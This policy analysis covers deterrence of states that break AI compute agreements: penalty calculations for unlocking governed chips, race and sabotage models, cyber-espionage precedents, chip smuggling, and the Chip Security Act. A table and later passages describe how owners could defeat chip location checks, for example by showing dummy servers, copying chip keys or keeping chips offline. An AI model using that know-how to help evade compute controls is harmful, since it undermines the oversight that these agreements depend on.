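More visits and larger penalties are much more effective together than separately. But the opportunity to cheat always keeps some value, because the state can wait until the inspector has used the last visit and then cheat safely. Even if the inspector announces a strategy, the state complies only while visits remain. A lottery that can trigger another visit on any day, however many there have been, removes this safe period.

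In von Stengel's model, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how much each violation is worth or how many have already succeeded. That would be useful for inspecting governed chips, since inspectors don't know the strategic value *S*. However, the model assumes that the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, and governments may be unable to impose a penalty proportional to tens of billions of dollars of strategic value.

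### How large the penalty has to be

In the original break-even example, unlocking 100,000 chips was worth $23.68 billion to the state and cost $4.0 billion. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of detecting the attack, investigators then have a 90% chance of attributing it to the state, and other governments then have a 50% chance of responding. The chance *q* that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.36. Let *P* be the cost of the penalty to the state.

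If the response comes too late to take away the gain, the attack is unprofitable when

23.68 − 4.0 − *qP* < 0

The penalty must then exceed 19.68/0.36, or about $54.7 billion.

If the response stops the state before it benefits, the state gets the $23.68 billion only when it escapes a response. The condition becomes

(1 − *q*) × 23.68 − 4.0 − *qP* < 0

and a penalty of about $31.0 billion is enough. The difference between the two penalties is exactly $23.68 billion, because losing the prize is itself a punishment of that size.

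Early detection is worth much more if a response is likely to follow. In the table, the chances of detection and attribution stay at 80% and 90%, and only the chance of a response changes.

| Chance of a response | Penalty needed if the state keeps its gain | Penalty needed if it loses its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $273bn | $250bn |
| 25% | $109bn | $86bn |
| 50% | $54.7bn | $31.0bn |
| 90% | $30.4bn | $6.7bn |
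| 100% | $27.3bn | $3.7bn |

Detecting the attack early reduces the necessary penalty by 87% when other governments always respond, but by only 9% when they seldom do. If they always respond but the attack is not detected early, the necessary penalty is still $27.3 billion.

If the state's overall chance of losing its gain in time were above 83%, no further penalty would be needed, because the attack would on average cost more than it earned. To reach 83%, detection, attribution and response would each have to succeed about 94% of the time. The previous section's illustrative chance of catching a state was only 19%. With that figure and a 50% chance of a response, the penalty needed would rise to about $208 billion if the state keeps its gain and $185 billion if it loses it.

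Chips that are harder to attack reduce the penalty needed to deter a state. At *q* = 0.36, every extra $1 billion in attack costs lowers that penalty by about $2.8 billion. Raising the attack cost from $10,000 to $50,000 per chip would add $4 billion to the total and reduce the penalty from $31.0 billion to about $19.9 billion. Chip protection can therefore be useful even when it raises the attack cost to far less than the $207,000 per chip that would deter the state by itself.

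A supplier probably could not impose a $31 billion penalty by refusing to sell chips. If the state would have paid $30,000 for each new chip and earned $36,800 from it, being denied a million chips would cost it only $6.8 billion. The loss would be greater if those chips also had strategic value, but governed chips are supposed to prevent the uses that give compute that value. Wider trade sanctions could reach $31 billion, but at a much higher cost to the countries imposing them.

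The necessary penalty also rises with *S*. If a crisis increased *S* from $20 billion to $60 billion, the penalty would have to rise from $31.0 billion to about $102 billion even if the response came in time. A treaty with a fixed schedule of penalties could therefore stop deterring violations during a crisis, when the parties most need it to.

### Two states in a race

Aarne and Petrie model a different punishment, in which the other side abandons the agreement. In their model, two major states or blocs have agreed to restrain AI development, and each can comply or secretly break the rules. If one detects a violation by the other, both race. This threat is more believable than most, because a state that finds its rival racing would probably want to race anyway.

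The model gives each outcome a value:

- If both sides comply, they keep the current balance of power and each gets 1.
- If they race and avoid catastrophe, the winner gets *U* and the loser gets 0.
- If the race ends in catastrophe, such as a great-power war or humans losing control of AI, both get 0. The chance of this is *d*.
- If there is no catastrophe, the first side to break the agreement wins with probability *w*.

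Neither side gains by breaking the agreement first as long as

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement is then stable if the first violator's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. If the other side detects the violation quickly, it soon starts racing too, and the first violator's chance stays close to 50%. Aarne and Petrie therefore think it plausible that verification could keep the agreement stable.

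The next table shows the highest chance of winning at which the agreement stays stable under other assumptions.

| Chance of catastrophe | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 | Winning worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 53% | 21% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% | 22% |
| One third | 100% | 75% | 30% |

Moving first presumably gives a state at least an even chance, so any figure below 50% means the agreement would fail. The result therefore depends heavily on *U*. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that wants unlimited territory and resources might put *U* between 2 and 10, while one content with its current position would put it near 1. A leader who expects a decisive and permanent advantage could easily choose 5, and faster detection alone would not then keep the agreement from failing.

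Aarne and Petrie base their figure for the risk of catastrophe on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They doubled this because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind, and because a catastrophe could fall short of extinction. Stability, though, depends on how large leaders believe the risk is, and they may not share the researchers' view.

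If the chance of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/*U*, a state is better off not racing, even if it is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/*U*, which doesn't follow from their condition. At *U* = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, so the agreement is safer than they claim. For any *U* above 2, the error makes the agreement look safer than it is.

They also acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to about 68%, because racing would be less frightening.

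Even a stable agreement can collapse through mistrust. Suppose the first violator has a 65% chance of winning, and two states that start racing together each have a 50% chance. With the other numbers from the main example, a state should comply if it trusts its rival, but should break the agreement if it thinks its rival is more than about 38% likely to be about to break it. Inspections can therefore prevent a violation by reassuring each side, even when neither is cheating.

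A state that is already ahead may not want to sign the agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

### Chips that report and chips that refuse

An agreement can require chips only to report how their owners use them, or also to block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie argue that agreements based only on verification may be more stable than those that also require blocking.

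Under a verification-only agreement, both sides have chips that can run anything. If one side is caught breaking the rules, the other can start racing at once, so the violator gains only a small lead. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to unlock its chips can race alone until its rival finds its own way around the restrictions.

In the main example, if the violator's chance of winning is 55% under verification alone, the expected value of cheating is 0.74, below the 1 it gets by complying. If locked chips raise that chance to 85%, the expected value of cheating rises to 1.15, so the locks would make the agreement less stable for a state that could break them.

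To commit a violation, a state must first develop an attack on the chip locks, and most states may fail. The locks could therefore make violations rarer but more dangerous. Designers might reduce the danger by letting each party unlock its own chips once an agreed group had confirmed a violation, although the release key would then be another secret worth stealing.

Another disadvantage of verification alone is that if the agreement collapses, both sides immediately have large amounts of unrestricted compute, and the resulting race could be very fast and dangerous. In the model, the higher risk of catastrophe discourages both sides from starting a race, but it also makes a collapse worse.

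Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a state could win a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. Its rival could not respond in time, so only chips that blocked the prohibited work would help. They don't think this is currently plausible if verification is close to real time. The exception would matter more for a stolen model, which a state might adapt within days.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

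A state that discovers a violation could also try to wreck its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

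Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to disable any rival project that might give its owner control of a superintelligence, or that its owner might lose control of. States could escalate through several steps:

1. Spying on the developers.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
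5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unconnected with AI.

They describe MAIM as the default because large data centres are vulnerable. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default, and adds that the threat alone might persuade countries to restrain their own developers.

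Despite its name, MAIM relies mainly on denial, since most of its steps are meant to stop the project. Sabotage would therefore count as a response that takes away the state's gain. In the 100,000-chip example, with no further penalty, the overall chance of stopping the project in time would have to be above 83% to deter the state.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. A state that gives up its project in response to a threat of sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well continue unless its chance of success is too low to justify the cost.

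In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that sabotage can stop a project so reliably. Developers can restart from saved progress. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the strategy exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. MIRI admits that these exercises are weak evidence. But if sabotage only causes delay, the threat would have to include wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

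Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM could help even if a rival persisted. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it protected its projects heavily and refused to negotiate, other states would learn something about its intentions. These are reasonable benefits, but they would slow a determined state rather than stop it.

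#### Red lines and visibility

MAIM also needs a red line, an action that others have said will provoke a response. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise. Hendrycks's example of a red line for AI is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that automation advances gradually, so a state can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A model built for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research.

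Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. But rivals may have left the grid alone for other reasons, such as fear of a conventional military response or a wish to save the capability for a war.

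In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see a rival's progress clearly enough for deterrence to work. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 apparently surprised senior American officials. Several laboratories working at many sites are also harder to watch than one large project, and a spy checking on a rival's progress can look just like one stealing its research.

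A government that cannot see a rival's AI work clearly might miss a breakthrough or bomb a data centre that was only serving customers. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to do so. MIRI adds that MAIM's plan to obtain inspections is circular, since a state would threaten sabotage to get inspections but would need inspections to know when sabotage was justified.

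Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, which at least proposes inspections and talks to reduce them. They also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough to intervene. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks. Their first reply is fair, but a threat that depends on good intelligence about rivals is still weak when that intelligence is poor, whatever the cause.

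Governed chips could give such a threat a clearer red line. MIRI favours drawing lines earlier, for example around chip factories or large concentrations of compute. It is easier to agree on whether somebody has opened a chip's enclosure than on whether AI research has become too automated. A few opened enclosures would hardly justify a missile attack, though, so they might be more useful as a reason for immediate inspections.

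#### Making defeat less frightening

Researchers at RAND have since looked for less aggressive alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

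Resilience to a rival's temporary lead in AI would make that lead worth less to the rival, without requiring any threat. Halving this value, *S*, from $20 billion to $10 billion would reduce the penalty needed after early detection from $31.0 billion to about $13.2 billion.

Deterrence by denial is hard to combine fully with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which depends on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Some resilience is still compatible with MAIM, because a country could protect its hospitals, power grid and armed forces without making its AI projects immune to sabotage.

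### When the threat of punishment fails

A state may expect the attack to give it such a large lead that nobody will dare to punish it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to compare this with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a surprise attack succeeds with probability π, costs *I* to attempt and brings retaliation worth *R* if it fails. The attack pays only if the prize is worth more than

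(*I* + (1 − π)*R*)/π

If *I* is small, *R* is $10 trillion and the attack has a 10% chance of success, fear of retaliation deters the attack unless the prize is worth more than about $90 trillion. In the paper's model of an AI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate and waiting offers no safety. That conclusion assumes complete domination, which is doubtful while the loser has nuclear submarines.

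A smaller chance of domination weakens punishment much less. In the earlier estimate of strategic value, the winner had a 10% chance of a decisive advantage. If the chips raised the state's chance of finishing first from 50% to 52%, it would have a 5.2% chance of escaping punishment through dominance. The penalty needed when it keeps its gain would rise only from $54.7 billion to $57.7 billion. If the state were 90% sure of dominance, the penalty would have to be about $547 billion with the same *S*, and *S* would presumably be far higher too. Punishment therefore works better against a state with a small chance of dominance than against one that is confident of achieving it.

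The punisher may also fear escalation. Suppose a response would cost it $5 billion in trade and create a 0.1% risk of a war that it counts as a $10 trillion loss. The expected cost is $15 billion. It might accept this to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that it considers a $20 billion threat. But once the rival has the advantage, punishment can't prevent it and only protects the punisher's reputation for keeping its word. Early detection therefore makes a response both more likely and more effective. The 50% chance in the penalty calculation should be lower when detection comes late.

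Nuclear weapons can make smaller violations safer. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can risk provocations that fall well short of one. Deterrence theorists call this the stability-instability paradox, and Yamashita uses it, among other ideas, to study NATO in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. Secretly unlocking some chips would be a provocation well short of nuclear war.

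In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks whose effects could be followed. The threats that worked came mostly from players who had already shown that they would act. In some games, opponents escalated against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because its restraint led them to expect no response. Language models lose nothing in a simulated war, so these results are weak evidence about real leaders, but they fit Schelling's concern with credibility. A government that ignored several small chip violations would find it harder to deter a large one.

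Some threats depend on allies. The United States designs most leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. The Netherlands and Japan make essential manufacturing equipment. If a response needed three governments and each had an independent 80% chance of joining, all three would join about 51% of the time. The violator could lower those odds by offering one of the governments a trade deal.

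Yamashita also discusses how allies fear abandonment, when an ally fails to help, and entrapment, when an ally drags them into a conflict they would rather avoid. A country with large chip-equipment sales in China might fear entrapment by the United States, while the United States might fear that the country would keep selling. Firm advance commitments reduce the fear of abandonment but can increase the fear of entrapment.

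A smaller penalty that one country can impose alone may therefore deter better than a larger one that needs a coalition. In the example with early detection, a threatened loss of $30 billion with a 50% chance of a response falls just short of deterring the state. A loss of $7 billion with a 90% chance is enough, if the country acting alone can also stop the training run in time.

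## What happened when states were caught: cyber intrusions and chip smuggling

The 50% chance of a response in the last section's penalty calculation was a guess, because nobody has publicly caught a state breaking a governed AI chip. The closest precedents are cyber espionage, where governments often accuse each other, and the smuggling of ordinary AI chips. In most of these cases the accused state lost little and carried on. The main exception is a drop in Chinese commercial hacking in the mid-2010s, whose cause is disputed.

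### The 2014 indictments and the 2015 agreement

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese army unit, Unit 61398, had stolen data from at least 141 organisations since 2006. The intruders kept access to a victim's network for 356 days on average. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers with hacking American makers of steel, aluminium, solar panels and nuclear reactors. China has never handed them over, so no court has tried them.

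In the summer of 2015 American officials threatened a more costly penalty, telling reporters that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. China sent a senior security official to Washington, and in September Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its own companies.

Intrusions did fall. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in its interests, and the number of networks they compromised each month dropped from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictments may have contributed, but Xi was also reorganising the army and prosecuting officers for corruption. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it saw, so a switch to stealthier methods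 would have looked like restraint. A rival company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at American firms starting the day after the agreement.

The lull didn't last, whatever its cause. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month US prosecutors charged two men with working with China's civilian intelligence service to steal from more than 45 technology companies. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose by breaking the agreement.

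The agreement was also limited to theft for commercial advantage. In June 2015 the US government had revealed that intruders had taken the personnel records of millions of federal employees and job applicants. American officials blamed China but never publicly punished it. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that American agencies would have done the same given the chance. A state that unlocked chips for a national AI programme would be acting more like the intruders who took those records than like a thief stealing a steel company's prices.

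### SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon

The altered SolarWinds updates, which let Russian intelligence into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, began going out in March 2020. FireEye discovered the operation that December after finding intruders in its own network. In April 2021 the Biden administration expelled ten Russian diplomats, sanctioned six technology companies and barred American banks from buying new rouble bonds directly from the Russian state. These measures were also a response to Russian interference in the 2020 election, so it is impossible to say how much of the punishment was for the hacking.

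About six weeks later, Microsoft reported that the same group had sent malicious emails to around 3,000 accounts while posing as the US aid agency. In November 2023 the group broke into Microsoft itself and read senior executives' emails. The sanctions did not stop the group, though they may have prevented something worse.

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a China-linked group that broke into phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and collected call records in bulk. The press first reported the campaign in autumn 2024. US officials initially thought it had lasted one or two years, but the FBI later traced it back to at least 2019 and counted victims in 80 countries.

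China faced almost no penalty for the campaign, even though the attribution was about as strong as it can be in cyber espionage. The US Treasury sanctioned one Chinese company in January 2025. The following month, according to Canada's cyber security agency, the same group probably broke into a Canadian telephone company's equipment. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and twelve other countries publicly named three Chinese companies that had supported the hacking. But in December, the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security because it wanted to preserve a trade truce.

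| Case | Time before discovery | Penalty | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 61398 | About a year per victim on average | Five indictments, then a threat of sanctions | Fewer detected intrusions for a few years, then more by other groups |
| SolarWinds | Nine months from the first altered update | Expulsions, sanctions on six companies, limits on bond purchases | New campaign within weeks |
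| Salt Typhoon | Up to five years | Sanctions on one company | Probable new intrusion within a month |

Governments also responded slowly. In both the SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon cases, sanctions came about four months after the first public reports. The inspection example in the section on nuclear safeguards allowed governments 45 days to stop a training run, and a 90-day run would have finished before either set of sanctions. Physical inspections might find a tampered chip sooner than these companies found the hackers, but they would not make governments decide any faster.

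The cyber record omits operations that nobody has discovered and those that governments cancelled for fear of discovery. If punishment works mainly by discouraging operations before they start, the public cases will understate its effect. Spying on a telephone network also gives a state a continuing reason to return, because it brings in new information every day, whereas a state that has unlocked a fleet of chips may not need to do it again for years. The 2015 threat came with a narrow demand that China could meet while continuing most of its spying, but a ban on secret frontier training might require a state to give up much more.

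### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who published a report on chip tracking with two colleagues in October 2026.

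Such estimates begin with the more than ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, which set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS then use statistical models for the harder step of estimating how much of the trade remains hidden. The true total is twice what investigators have seen if they have found half of the trade, and ten times as much if they have found a tenth.

Epoch AI's blog post *Chip Smuggling* (2026) therefore gives a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalent chips by the end of 2025. Even the lowest figure is nine times the 32,000 chips needed for the forbidden training run in the earlier example.

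An Nvidia spokesperson called smuggling a "nonfactor" and said that diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That figure covers only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some chips had been diverted to China, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports.

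Some new evidence doesn't depend on court cases. The security company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned that a proxy could make chips located elsewhere appear to be there, and that it had not established any violation.

Will Depue, an American researcher, examined finished models instead. Before training starts, a program fills a model with pseudorandom numbers, and the type of chip affects how they are arranged. Depue claims that traces of this arrangement survive training, and that six recent Chinese models carry the pattern of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips (Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*). The method correctly identified the type of chip for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. A match doesn't prove smuggling, though, because Chinese developers have also rented restricted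 chips in data centres abroad, and the method identifies only the type of chip. A developer that knew about the method could presumably defeat it by generating the starting numbers on a different type of chip.

### Who gets punished

The largest American chip-smuggling prosecution began in New York in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, over the diversion of AI servers to China. The case concerns $2.5 billion of servers. According to the indictment, the group showed inspectors dummy servers while the real ones went to China. The Vanguard USA reports that a broker has pleaded guilty.

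In an earlier case in Texas, a businessman and his company admitted illegally exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. A November 2025 indictment described routes through Thailand and Malaysia, Asianet Newsable reported. On 1 October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore (El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026)). Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over exports of B300s. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that American investigators have also hidden trackers in some shipments to build cases.

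The response to the biggest alleged scheme has been slower. According to El Español, Reuters reported that a former executive of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had arranged at least $7.5 billion of shipments to Chinese companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months, but that the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It restricted exports to Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November 2026, almost a month after *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence considered the former executive a Chinese asset.

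These penalties fell on brokers, resellers and their employees. The Chinese companies that used the chips mostly lost only the shipments that investigators intercepted, and the Chinese government lost nothing directly.

### What Beijing does about the trade

The evidence that the Chinese government directs the smuggling is weak. The most specific evidence is the reported intelligence finding about the Megaspeed executive, but officials have not published what it is based on, and Huang testified that he never believed she was a spy. Smugglers also don't need government instructions, because Chinese companies will pay them well.

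There is better evidence that the government has tolerated the trade. In 2024 Reuters found public tender documents in which Chinese military institutes and state universities bought small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs had done little about chips exported in breach of American rules as long as the importer paid duty, but was now cracking down to help domestic chipmakers.

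The Chinese government can also hold back legal imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in late 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. A government with that much control over legal chips could probably do more to obstruct smugglers.

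If a state merely tolerates smuggling, other governments have no obvious official to sanction and no order to expose. American policy also makes severe punishment harder to justify. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had yet shipped. The approved total is almost twice the number smuggled in two years, according to the estimate Tavenner cites.

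### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exported AI chips easier to trace. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Under the committee text quoted by Rehman, the Commerce Department would have one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for each exported chip, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce would also have a year to write a rule requiring reports when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, including when there are signs of tampering or spoofing. The 2025 version had allowed 180 days for both.

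Stronger mechanisms against tampering could take much longer. Commerce would have two years after enactment to assess them and up to two more to require them. If it used all four years, today's chips would probably be obsolete for frontier training by then. The March text also changed "shall" to "may", so Commerce might never require them.

The act is mainly a tool for finding chips. The 2025 draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

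#### Can the industry do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account.

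Foster wants the bill to pass, but other sources give his account some support. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that software-based checks using signal delays seemed feasible and relatively cheap. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

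Cost is also a weak objection. CSIS puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or at most $2.50 per chip a year across 5 million chips. CSIS also reports the criticism that a state could fool the checks with proxies or artificial delays, but added delay doesn't help if the regulator relies on the speed of light and treats uncertain locations as forbidden (see the first section). CSIS's point about silent chips is more serious, because some data centres have no outside internet connection and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

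#### The December 2026 defence bill

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the act and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The scandal over Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive gave the measures new support that autumn. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming House speaker, asked for "ironclad" restrictions in the defence bill (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

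On that date, Congress had not yet decided whether to include the Chip Security Act in the final bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Support from congressional leaders did not guarantee passage, since another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, had been dropped from the final defence bill a year earlier. Lawmakers were also circulating revised wording, so any law could differ from the March text.

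### What the checks could detect

The act's value would depend on which of its permitted methods Commerce chose.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a dishonest owner could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic inspection | Missing chips | Show dummy servers, or borrow chips for the day |
| Company attestation | Honest mistakes and poor records | Lie |
| Ping-based location check | Chips that answer from too far away or stop answering | Copy the chip's key, or let a forbidden user rent the chip where it is |

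CSET concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based checks are currently secure and accurate enough to qualify. Its researchers compared the two in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. That is good evidence about cost within their model. But the researchers also say pings have serious limitations, and Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling pings would deter "unknowable".

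The easiest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to leave the chip offline. Under the March text, a chip's failure to respond should lead to a report. But if 2% of 5 million exported chips were idle or disconnected for innocent reasons, officials would have 100,000 unresponsive chips to account for. The Commerce bureau that enforces export controls has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It could start with resellers whose chips stop responding in large groups soon after delivery.

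These checks could deter the resellers and brokers in the recent prosecutions, because they live or trade in countries where they can be arrested and need suppliers to keep selling to them. The checks would do much less to deter the final user in China, who is beyond the reach of American courts, and almost nothing to deter a state that doesn't mind being discovered. A state that did want to hide could try to extract the keys that identify its chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. The prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests and not against a state laboratory.

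### Why smugglers have not needed to break chips

The smuggled chips had no location check or operating licence to defeat, and smugglers got them by setting up front companies and falsifying paperwork. Neither the smugglers' success nor the lack of technical attacks in these cases shows how well chips with such controls would resist attack.

One smuggling deal gives some idea of how much cheaper the alternative to an attack is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg account of an Indian pharmaceutical company sending Russia more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million, or at most $37,500 per chip. A buyer who can get ungoverned chips in large numbers near that price has little reason to pay $207,000, or even $70,000, to unlock a governed one.

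If location checks and prosecutions make smuggling difficult, and the ungoverned chips already in circulation become obsolete, states that now rely on brokers will have a stronger reason to attack the chips themselves. Under the deadlines in the March text, the location checks could arrive about three years before any requirement for stronger protection against tampering.
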